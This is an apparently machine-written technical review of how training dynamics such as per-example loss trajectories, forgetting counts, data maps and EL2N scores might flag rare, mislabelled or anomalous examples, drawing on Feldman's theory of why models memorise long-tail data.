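# Training dynamics as signals for detecting rare or anomalous behaviour in generative models

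## What is being detected, and what a training run records

Training dynamics are the changes in a model's predictions, losses and gradients on given examples during training. Researchers mostly use them to inspect training sets. An example on which a model improves late, or improves and then gets worse again, may be worth checking because it may be rare or mislabelled. Training a generative model, which produces new text, images or sound resembling its training data, yields the same kind of record, which might also help developers notice unusual output when the model is in public use.

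Much of the evidence comes from supervised models such as image classifiers, and it may or may not carry over to models that generate text or images. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of research on memorisation, distinguishes the two types of learning. In supervised learning, every training example pairs an input with its correct output. In generative learning, the examples have no such outputs, and the model has to learn the structure of the data.

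### How a generative model trains

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop in which a forward pass computes the loss over a batch of examples, a backward pass computes the gradients (how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes), and an optimiser uses the gradients to update the parameters.

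The per-example loss of a sequence x with N tokens is the average negative log-probability of its tokens:

$$\ell(\theta; x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and the logarithm is natural. Suppose a text ends in "left the fjord", the loss covers only those three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.01. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 4.61, so the loss is their average, 1.84, and most of it comes from "fjord". If further training raises the probability of "fjord" to 0.2, the loss drops to 0.84. Because the loss is an average, one bizarre word in a long, ordinary document has little effect on it. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million adds only about 0.014.

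Diffusion models, the usual design for image generators, train on a different task. The training program takes an image, mixes in random noise at a randomly chosen strength t, and asks the network to predict the noise ε. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$\ell(\theta; x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where x_t is the noisy image. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. The expectation in the formula makes record-keeping harder than for text: a training step draws one noise pattern and one strength, so the same image scored twice yields two different losses. A usable per-example loss needs an average over many draws.

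### Checkpoints, trajectories and their cost

A training program normally logs one number per step, the mean loss of the batch. It computes a loss for each example during the forward pass, but discards these losses after averaging them. Keeping them would take little storage. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents 16 open language models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, built for research on training. Each model trained for about 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, which comes to some 146 million losses per model, or roughly 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes each.

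Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters at one point in training, take far more room. Developers save them mainly so that a crashed run can resume. Han and colleagues calculate that the parameters alone take 2 bytes each in 16-bit format, while a snapshot from which training can resume exactly takes 14 bytes per parameter, because the optimiser keeps a higher-precision copy of the parameters and two running averages of the gradients. *LLMTailor* (2026) also puts the full snapshot at at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the parameters alone take 24 gigabytes and the full snapshot takes 168. Public releases, including Pythia's, usually leave out the optimiser's data, so anyone who later wants to reconstruct an exact update has to estimate that data.

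Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. A loss trajectory is the sequence of losses on one example across such checkpoints, or across epochs, an epoch being one full pass through the training data. Trajectories can also describe an average over many examples. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives one for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a fixed sample of text from its training corpus:

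| Training step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 3.734 | 3.140 | 2.964 | 2.801 | 2.677 |

Pythia models train on about a million sequences between consecutive later checkpoints. If the loss on one of those sequences falls sharply when the model trains on it and rises again within a few hundred steps, the checkpoints will probably not show either change.

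Reconstructing trajectories after training also takes computation. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts a forward pass at about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter per token and a full training step at 6. Scoring the entire training set at one checkpoint therefore takes a third of the computation of the original run, and doing so at all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take more computation than fifty runs. Researchers sample checkpoints instead. Most experiments in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), for example, cover seven evenly spaced Pythia checkpoints.

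### One pass or many

An image classifier typically goes through its training set many times, so recording the loss once per epoch gives dozens of readings for each image, each taken after further training on it. Large language models go through most of their data about once. The standard Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a text collection of 334 billion, so they never finished a pass. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the open OLMo 2 models made one pass at 1 and 7 billion parameters, 1.2 passes at 13 billion and 1.5 at 32 billion.

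In a single pass, the log records one loss per sequence, computed just before the model learns from that sequence, so the losses come from different stages of training. Going by the table above, the same passage would have a loss about 1.06 higher at step 1,000 than at step 10,000 because the model was worse then. Ranking sequences by their raw losses therefore partly ranks them by their order in the data. Checkpoints avoid this because each one can score every example at the same stage.

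Even the number of passes over the data can be ambiguous. Biderman and colleagues also trained Pythia models for about one and a half epochs on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates, which had 207 billion tokens. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that the program cuts documents into fixed-length sequences, and that the second half-epoch contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences. For the open model family in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers set one epoch at 5.93 trillion tokens and stopped training the 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion, but the mix included up to seven copies of the best web documents, so one epoch could include seven exposures to the same document.

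Repeating training data is becoming more common as developers run short of fresh text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters and found that a token in its second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeats fell to half the value of fresh text after four to five epochs at small training budgets and after about ten at the largest. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also treats many epochs over a fixed corpus as the future of pretraining. Fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that follows the main run, already repeats its data. In one three-epoch run on a 7-billion-parameter model, reproduced in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), the loss steps down at each epoch boundary as the data repeats. Methods that need several readings per example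 therefore suit fine-tuning better than most of today's large training runs.

### Five kinds of unusual example

An "anomaly" in training data or outputs can mean any of five things. The last column gives the expected behaviour of the loss for each, though experiments may contradict it.

| Kind | Example | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but valid | A correct recipe in Faroese in a mostly English corpus | High at first, slow to fall |
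| Mislabelled | A photograph of a ferry with a caption about a lighthouse | High until the model memorises the pair |
| Duplicated | A software licence that thousands of web pages repeat | Falls early and far |
| Out-of-distribution | A string of amino-acid letters, given to a model that has read only news | Often high |
| Harmful but common | A phishing email of a type that fills the web | Ordinary or low |

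Rare and mislabelled examples are the hardest pair to separate. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, distinguish classes with few members, valid but atypical examples within a class, and noise such as wrong labels. They say that current frameworks conflate atypical examples with noise. A developer who deletes every example whose loss stays high will discard valid rare examples, such as a Faroese recipe, along with errors, such as a miscaptioned image of a ferry. Usynin and colleagues call rare and mislabelled examples statistically indistinguishable at training time when the data have a long tail of rare cases. That claim rests on the theory behind the memorisation score, which compares models trained with and without a given example. It does not rule out separating the two with a richer record of training.

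For generative models, the word "mislabelled" makes sense only where someone has supplied a target, such as a caption or the answer to a question in a fine-tuning set. A web page has no label, and Usynin and colleagues note that memorisation is often harder to measure where labels are missing.

Duplication is common in web data. Exact copies made up 67% of the 38.7 billion web documents that the Olmo 3 team collected, and removing them left 12.8 billion. Duplication can disguise other problems, because a model will learn a false claim that appears on ten thousand sites as easily as it learns the licence text. Harmful material in general raises the same difficulty, because the loss measures how predictable a text is, and a phishing email can be very predictable.

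### Two questions

These signals raise two questions. The first is whether they can sort training examples, so that the loss records of rare, mislabelled and duplicated examples differ reliably from those of typical ones. The second is whether they can flag inputs and outputs the model never trained on, such as a strange user request or an anomalous output. An output is anomalous if it departs from the model's usual behaviour in a way its developers would want to examine. Signals that work on training examples may not work on new material, for mathematical reasons.

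Suppose the model takes one small, plain gradient step on a training example z, with step size α. The loss on some other text x then changes by approximately

$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x)\approx-\alpha\,\nabla\ell(\theta_s;x)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_s;z)$$

The loss on x falls if the two gradients point in similar directions and rises if they oppose each other. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version for AdamW, the optimiser behind most language models, with extra terms for momentum and weight decay, the steady shrinking of parameters. When x is itself a training example, some of the steps have z = x. The product is then the squared length of the gradient, so the step pushes the loss on x down. A new input has no such steps in its history. Anyone who holds the old checkpoints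 can still compute its loss at each one, but those losses reflect only what the model learned from other data. A score that measures the model's response to training on an example, such as the drop in loss right after exposure, is therefore undefined for a new input.

However, some evidence suggests that loss trajectories can carry information about text the model has not yet seen. Eichin and colleagues tracked 64 sequences that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model could recite by the end of training. Half had more than five copies in the training data and half had at most five. Each group was compared with control sequences that had similar numbers of copies but that the model could not recite. The losses of the much-copied sequences separated from those of their controls by step 256, and the losses of the rare ones did so by step 1,000. At step 1,000 the model had processed only 0.7% of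 its data, so it had probably not yet seen most of the rare sequences. If so, their early gap must come largely from how predictable they were given everything else the model had read. Predictability alone, though, is not enough to show that something is wrong.

Anomalous outputs are harder to detect than anomalous inputs. A model generates text from tokens that it assigns a fairly high probability, so its output usually has a low loss under that same model, whatever the content. Novelty is a poor guide too, because an output unlike anything in the training data may be a good joke or a correct proof. Researchers can also relabel a fixed training set by hand until they know what is in it, whereas requests to a deployed model keep changing, and nobody knows how many anomalies there are.

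### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose 1,000 outputs include 50 anomalies, and the detector flags 40 of the anomalies and 95 of the 950 normal outputs. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of anomalies it catches, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases it wrongly flags, 95 out of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are anomalies, 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Unlike the two rates, precision falls as anomalies become rarer.

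Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random anomaly scores above a random normal case, with a tie counting as half. If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC gives weight even to thresholds that no operator would choose, such as one that flags half of all normal outputs. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore differ widely in the share of anomalies they catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

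An AUROC also depends on which two groups are being compared. A score that ranks rare and mislabelled examples equally high can have an AUROC close to 1 for separating them from typical examples, but only 0.5 for separating rare examples from mislabelled ones.

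## Why theory expects rare examples to be memorised

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) showed that, under certain assumptions, a model has to memorise both rare and mislabelled examples to predict as well as possible. So when a score ranks both kinds equally high, the cause may be more fundamental than a poor score.

He started from a puzzle about image and text classifiers, which typically fit 95 to 100% of their training examples even when they get only 50 to 80% of new examples right. The same training methods reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even when researchers replace all its labels with random ones. Standard theory treats such close fitting as a fault that should be removed by regularisation, which means any technique that restrains a model from fitting its data too closely. Yet the most accurate models fitted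 their data this closely anyway.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for instance, contains photographs of many species, taken close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail of others are rare. The learning algorithm is not given their frequencies, and often cannot predict a subpopulation's label without a training example from it. In a sample of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once, and Feldman calls these lone examples singletons.

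The value of memorising a singleton depends on how common its subpopulation is. If about one case in n belongs to it, the model will probably encounter more such cases, and the memorised label improves its predictions on all of them. If only one case in n² belongs to it, the learner still sees a single example, but the label will almost never matter.

One of Feldman's mixtures shows why it matters that the learner doesn't know the subpopulations' frequencies. Half of all cases come from n/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/n, and the other half from n²/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/n². With n = 50,000, a sample would contain about 9,200 singletons from the more common subpopulations and about 25,000 from the very rare ones. Getting the 9,200 wrong would lower accuracy by about 18 percentage points, while getting the 25,000 wrong would lower it by about 0.001 points. A learner that knew the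 frequencies would fit only the 9,200, but one that doesn't has to fit all 34,200 to be sure of keeping the useful ones.

### The cost of not fitting singletons

Feldman's main theorem gives this cost for any learning procedure A:

$$\text{err}(A)\;\ge\;\text{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}\right]$$

Here err(A) is the expected error rate on new cases, opt is the lowest error rate that any procedure can achieve, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once in the sample:

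$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p^2(1-p)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where p is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once in n draws is proportional to p(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is an average of the possible frequencies, weighted by that chance.

Feldman's proof assumes that labels carry no information about frequencies. Every subpopulation that appears once in the sample therefore has the same expected frequency, τ₁, and each one that A labels wrongly adds τ₁ to A's expected error. The best procedure labels every subpopulation in the sample correctly and guesses the rest as well as it can.

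Suppose n is 50,000, 2,000 subpopulations appear once, and each has an expected frequency of 1/n. A learner that gets all of them wrong loses 2,000 × 1/50,000 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points of accuracy. If it guessed at random among ten classes, it would get about 200 of them right and lose 3.6 points.

Feldman's example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the sample are singletons and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Not fitting the singletons raises the error by about 7 percentage points in a ten-class problem, where the lowest achievable error is about 15%. In a two-class problem, where half of all guesses are right, it raises the error by 4 points, and the lowest achievable error is 8.5%.

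A second theorem allows for wrong labels. It multiplies the extra error from not fitting singletons by a margin κ, which is how much more likely the recorded label is to be correct than any other label, given the rest of the data. With κ = 0.8, the 4 points in the first example become 3.2. Fitting every singleton is still the best policy, even though some labels are wrong. But if a mislabelled example comes from a subpopulation with many correctly labelled members, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

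### The memorisation score

A model that fits a singleton has not necessarily memorised it, because it might have worked out the label from other examples. Feldman therefore compares models that had the example in their training data with models that did not:

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

S is the training set, S^{∖i} is the same set without example i, and h is a model that A produces. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. Suppose a team trains 100 models with a photograph of a rare heron and 100 without it. If 97 models in the first group and 12 in the second label the photograph correctly, the score is about 0.85. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

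By definition, a model's chance of error on a training example equals its chance of error when trained without that example, minus the memorisation score. If models almost never classify the heron correctly without training on it, they can fit it only by memorising it. The expected score, averaged over the training set, almost exactly equals the gap between training and test accuracy. A classifier with 100% accuracy on training images and 70% on new ones therefore has an average score of about 0.3, although this average does not identify the memorised images.

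Usynin and colleagues point out that the score can also apply to generative models if we replace the probability of predicting the label correctly with a performance measure that needs no label. For a language model, the negative per-example loss could serve as this measure.

### Why rare examples should be learned late

Feldman's theorem concerns the finished model and has no bearing on when the model fits each example. The reason to expect rare examples to come late lies in the gradients. The earlier formula for a step on one example extends to a step that averages over all n training examples, which changes the loss on example x by approximately

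$$\Delta\ell(x)\approx-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{z}\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\nabla\ell(z)$$

where α is the step size. The loss on x therefore falls fastest when many other examples push the parameters the same way.

In a simple case, a training set has 1,001 examples whose gradients all have length 1. The gradients of 1,000 common examples point in the same direction, and the gradient of the one rare example is at right angles to them. Each step with learning rate α lowers the loss on a common example by about 1,000α/1,001 and the loss on the rare one by about α/1,001. The rare example's loss falls a thousand times more slowly because no other example's gradient points in its direction. Tripling the length of its gradient would make its loss fall nine times faster, which is still over a hundred times slower than for the common examples. Adding nine examples like it would make its loss fall about ten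 times faster. Real gradients are less tidy and change as the model learns, so rare examples tend to be learned late, but not always.

The same sum suggests that the loss on some mislabelled examples changes differently from the loss on rare ones. If a mislabelled example looks like the 1,000 common ones, its gradient may point in the opposite direction to theirs. Its loss then rises by about α per step at first, and starts to fall only after the model has learned the common examples and their gradients have shrunk. A mislabelled example that resembles nothing else in the data has no such gradients opposing its own, so its loss would fall slowly, like that of a valid rare example.

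Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, provide some evidence on when memorisation happens. They gave each ImageNet image a random label and added a layer to an image classifier to predict these labels. Because the labels are unrelated to the images, the layer can predict many of them only if the classifier's internal features identify individual images. By the end of training a ViT-B/32 classifier (about 88 million parameters), the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels. Its accuracy began to rise slightly before epoch 20, when the classifier's training and test accuracy started to diverge.

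To check whether the low early accuracy meant only that the new layer needed more training, the researchers froze the classifier after each epoch and trained a fresh layer on it from scratch. Accuracy was still low for the early epochs, so the classifier developed its image-specific features late. They also cite Baldock and colleagues (2021), who observed that deep models learn patterns shared by many examples before those specific to a few. However, the random-label experiment did not compare rare images with common ones, so it supports late memorisation more directly than late learning of rare examples.

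### Gradient direction at the edge of stability

In the example with 1,001 gradients, direction matters more than length. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of direction in a particular regime of training. The loss curves more sharply along some directions in parameter space than along others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Its largest eigenvalue λ₁ is the sharpest curvature, and the corresponding eigenvector v₁ is the direction of that curvature.

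Each step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement along v₁ by 1 − αλ₁. The displacement shrinks if αλ₁ is below 2, but above 2 each step overshoots by more than the last. With a step size α of 0.01, the threshold is a curvature λ₁ of 200. In practice, the curvature often climbs to the threshold and stays there, while the parameters swing back and forth along v₁ without diverging. This regime, in which αλ₁ ≈ 2, is called the edge of stability.

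Kwag and colleagues score each group of examples k by its influence along v₁:

$$(\nabla\ell_k\cdot v_1)^2=\lVert\nabla\ell_k\rVert^2\cos^2\varphi_k$$

where ∇ℓ_k is the gradient of the group's average loss and φ_k is its angle to v₁. Scores that use only the size of the gradient leave out the second factor. A group with a gradient of length 3 and cos²φ = 0.04 scores 0.36, while one with a gradient of length 1 and cos²φ = 0.81 scores 0.81, so the group with the smaller gradient has more influence.

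Their main experiment trained a small network of about 1.8 million parameters on 10,000 images of cars and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They tracked four groups of 50 images: typical ones, ones near the boundary between the classes, typical ones with flipped labels, and atypical ones, which they made by shifting the pixel values far from the class average while keeping the correct label. When training reached the edge of stability, they split the run in two. They kept the step size the same in one copy, which stayed at the edge, and halved it in the other, which left the edge. The loss on atypical and mislabelled images fell faster at the edge, while the loss on typical and boundary images fell faster away from it.

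This advantage came mostly from shifting the atypical images along one shared line. Shifting each image equally far in its own random direction instead cut the group's score by an order of magnitude and removed most of the advantage. The combined push of k examples grows roughly in proportion to k when they push in the same direction, but only with √k when their directions are random. For eight examples, that is 8 against 2.8. In a toy network with 50 neurons, eight atypical points with a shared direction had a lower loss than the ordinary data by the time training reached the edge, while eight scattered points had a loss at least 300 times higher than the aligned ones. A small group with a strong shared feature may therefore be learned early, so the expectation that rare examples are learned late applies best to isolated ones.

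The result also depends on the loss. The main experiment used squared error, under which even confidently classified examples can keep sizeable gradients. Language models use cross-entropy, under which gradients almost vanish once the model predicts an example confidently. When the experiment used cross-entropy, the atypical images lost their influence, and only the mislabelled ones gained from the edge.

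Timing affected the result for unaltered images too. Before training reached the edge, the rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and the alignment of its gradient with v₁ was −0.11. At the edge it was 0.39, and later in training it turned negative. So gradient alignment at a single checkpoint could rank atypical images high or low, depending on when the developer saved the checkpoint.

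These results may not carry over to large generative models. On small ImageNet pictures, the advantage for atypical images held with two or three classes but not with five or ten, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each position. Most of the experiments computed each training step from the whole training set, and none used AdamW or a similar optimiser.

### Is memorisation really necessary?

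Feldman's conclusion depends on the data having many subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. If every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer than that, fitting singletons brings almost no benefit, however many there are. In one such case, with n = 50,000, ignoring all singletons raises the error by at most 0.002 percentage points.

The conclusion also requires that what a model learns from one member of a subpopulation carries over to the others, a property Feldman calls coupling. If it carries over at only half strength, the 4 points in the first example become 2. He shows that coupling holds for nearest-neighbour classifiers when the subpopulations are well separated, and for some linear classifiers with many input dimensions. He argues only that it is likely for deep networks. The label must also be hard to predict from the rest of the data. Memorising a photograph of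 a heron helps a model less if it has already learned about herons from other sources.

Feldman cites evidence from differentially private training, which strictly limits the effect of any one example on the model and so prevents it from memorising individual labels. In one study he cites, private training reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, while ordinary training reached 99.2% and 92.8%. Other work found that private models failed mostly on outliers and atypical images. Feldman accepts that better private methods would probably close some of the gap, so limits on memorisation may not account for all of it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, later tested the theory on image datasets and found that removing memorised examples from the training set lowered accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*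 (2022) tested the theory on language tasks.

Becker and colleagues tried to suppress memorisation directly by penalising the classifier whenever the added layer predicted the random labels. The penalty could push the layer's accuracy down to chance. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% for ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. It fell, even under a light penalty, for WideResNet-16-4, a network of about 2.8 million parameters, on CIFAR-100. They suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset has too few examples of many of its patterns.

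The ImageNet result does not contradict the theorem. Feldman compares a learner with the best possible one, and a classifier that gets almost a third of test images wrong is probably far from that. The penalty may have fixed other faults that caused more errors than the lost memorisation did. Still, the result weakens the argument that a model needs to memorise as much as it does in practice.

Memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows this for a linear model in which each example combines several features, some of which appear only once in training. If the model fits its training data, its expected squared error on a test example that combines t of these features is at most about σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the label noise.

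They found a similar effect in networks that added three numbers shown as pictures, after inserting handwritten characters from classes that each appeared once in training. Networks that processed each picture separately and memorised the training data did well on tests with two of these characters, while networks with strong weight decay, which prevented memorisation, did much worse. Memorising an example can therefore help more than the frequency of its own subpopulation would suggest.

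All of this theory concerns models that predict a label or a number. Feldman mentions follow-up work showing that, for some natural kinds of data, near-optimal accuracy requires memorising information about whole examples, not just their labels. That is closer to what language models do, but his own bound does not measure how much accuracy they would lose by not memorising.

### Why this limits detectors

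Everything in a training log follows from the training data, the design of the model and the random choices made during training. In Feldman's simplest model, none of these contains any information about which singletons come from useful subpopulations, so any score computed from the log, however detailed, would separate useful singletons from useless ones with an AUROC of 0.5. In the mixture with 34,200 singletons, about 27% are useful. A developer who used such a score to choose 10,000 singletons to delete should expect to lose about 2,700 useful ones and more than 5 points of accuracy.

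The theoretical model treats subpopulations as items with no resemblance to one another, but real examples carry more information. A photograph of a ferry resembles other photographs of ferries, and a caption about a lighthouse conflicts with them. Li and colleagues warn that privacy methods meant to suppress noise also discard valid atypical examples that matter for fairness. They cite work by Carlini and colleagues in which separately trained models agreed more often on valid rare examples than on outliers.

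A detector can therefore beat the theoretical limit only where an example's content is enough to identify it, or where a trusted model or a human reviewer has information that the training set lacks. Wrong labels should be easiest to find among many similar, correctly labelled examples. Feldman observes, however, that the mislabelled examples in most benchmark datasets are relatively atypical and have few such neighbours.

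## Scores computed from the log of one training run

Several widely used scores condense an example's training record into one or two numbers. Researchers proposed them between 2018 and 2021 for classifiers, mostly to find unnecessary training examples. The scores use each example's recorded label and the model's predictions or gradients at different points in training. None uses outside information about which examples are valid.

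### Forgetting events

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted each example's forgetting events, the steps at which a classifier that had classified the example correctly starts to classify it wrongly. Checking every example after every update would take too much compute, so they checked each one only when it came up in a batch, about once per epoch. Their count is therefore a lower bound. An example that the model never classifies correctly has no forgetting events, but they ranked it as if it had infinitely many.

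A network forgets an example when training on other examples raises that example's loss. Toneva and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that a network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, then trained a network on the two groups in turn, switching every 20 epochs. Accuracy on the never-forgotten group fell only slightly while the network trained on the forgotten group, but accuracy on the forgotten group fell sharply while it trained on the never-forgotten group. Apparently, training on unusual images helps the network with ordinary ones more than training on ordinary images helps it with unusual ones.

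Random fluctuation explains little of this. When the researchers replaced the real updates with shuffled gradients, the network forgot most examples less than once and none more than twice. The number of forgetting events also reflects more than late learning, since its rank correlation with the point at which the network first got an example right was only 0.56.

### Confidence and variability

A forgetting count reduces each prediction to right or wrong. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, kept the probability p_e that the model gave to the recorded label y of input x at the end of each epoch e. Confidence is the mean of these probabilities over E epochs, and variability is their standard deviation:

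$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e(y\mid x)\qquad\qquad\hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e(y\mid x)-\hat\mu\right)^2}$$

A data map plots every example by its confidence and variability. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy-to-learn", those with low confidence and low variability are "hard-to-learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous". A coarser third measure, correctness, is the share of epochs in which the model predicted the recorded label.

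The names can mislead, because variability does not depend on the order of the values. The probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have the same standard deviation whether they rise steadily or jump about. The interquartile range of an example's losses, another measure of spread, does not depend on order either.

### Error and gradient norms early in training

Data maps and forgetting counts need most of a training run. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for scores that work after a few epochs. Their GraNd score is the expected length of an example's gradient, ‖∇ℓ(z)‖. Leaving example z out of a single gradient step changes the loss on another example x by at most about α‖∇ℓ(x)‖‖∇ℓ(z)‖, by the earlier formula. An example with a short gradient therefore has little effect on what else the model learns in that step, though a long gradient does not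 guarantee a large effect.

The second score, EL2N, needs no gradients. It is the expected length of the error vector:

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x)-y\rVert_2$$

Here p(x) lists the model's probabilities for all classes, and y is a list with 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, the length is √2 times the probability given to the wrong class. In both scores, the expectation is over training runs with different random seeds. Paul and colleagues averaged the scores over ten runs and found the averaging essential for choosing which examples to remove. The scores need only the start of each run, but they usually need several runs.

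*Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) shows that in a classifier with one linear layer, the gradient's length, which GraNd measures, equals the length of the error vector times the length of the input. An untrained ten-class model gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so every image's error vector has a length of about 0.95. Before training, GraNd therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the pixel values. Kirsch also found a strong correlation between GraNd before training and input length in deep networks.

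Paul and colleagues originally reported that GraNd scores from untrained networks could identify important images. Kirsch traced this result to a bug in a software library, which loaded the latest checkpoint instead of the one at step 0, so the "untrained" scores came from trained networks. Paul and colleagues have since withdrawn the claim. However, Kirsch reproduced their results for EL2N at epoch 20, and GraNd scores from a few epochs into training also worked.

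### Four examples at five epochs

The table below shows the scores for four invented examples in a two-class problem, where the model's prediction is correct if the recorded label has a probability above 0.5. The EL2N values are for a single run.

| Example | Probability of recorded label, epochs 1–5 | Forgetting events | Confidence | Variability | EL2N, epoch 1 | EL2N, epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
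| Typical | 0.70, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Rare | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 0.95 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 1.27 | 0.28 |
| Ambiguous | 0.60, 0.40, 0.70, 0.45, 0.60 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Mislabelled | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.60 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 1.34 | 1.27 |

Only the ambiguous example has forgetting events, because the model gets it wrong at epochs 2 and 4 after getting it right. The other three score zero because the model never gets them wrong after learning them. The mislabelled example's score depends on when training stops. After four epochs the model has not yet learned it, so it would rank as infinitely forgotten. After five the model has learned it, and it ties with the typical example at zero.

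Confidence separates the typical and mislabelled examples from the rest, but the rare example (0.49) scores close to the ambiguous one (0.55). Variability separates those two, but in the opposite direction to a data map's labels. The rare example has the highest variability because its probability climbs so far, so a data map would place it in the "ambiguous" region. The ambiguous example, whose prediction wavers, has the same variability as the typical one.

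EL2N depends heavily on the epoch at which it is computed. At epoch 1 it barely distinguishes the rare example (1.27) from the mislabelled one (1.34). By epoch 4 the gap between them is wide, but at epoch 5 the mislabelled example and the ambiguous one both score 0.57.

Confidence and variability together separate all four trajectories. But the rare and mislabelled trajectories differ in shape only because the mislabelled one rises later. The trajectory of a rare example with no similar neighbours could rise just as late, and then no score computed from these probabilities could distinguish it from that of a mislabelled example.

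### Training on part of the data

The first experiments tested whether the scores could be used to identify which examples matter for accuracy. Toneva and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on a copy with the pixels of every image scrambled in the same way. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. They then removed the least-forgotten images and retrained from scratch.

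| Dataset | Images never forgotten in any of five runs | Share removed with little or no loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55,012 (91.7%) | 80% |
| Scrambled MNIST | 45,181 (75.3%) | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,628 (31.3%) | 30% |

"An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning" found that removing the 35% of CIFAR-10 images the network forgot least often lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, while removing images at random lowered it quickly. When blocks of 5,000 images with similar forgetting counts were removed, accuracy fell more for blocks that had been forgotten more often, except at the very top of the ranking, where the drop became smaller again. The paper suggests that some of the most forgotten images are outliers or have wrong labels.

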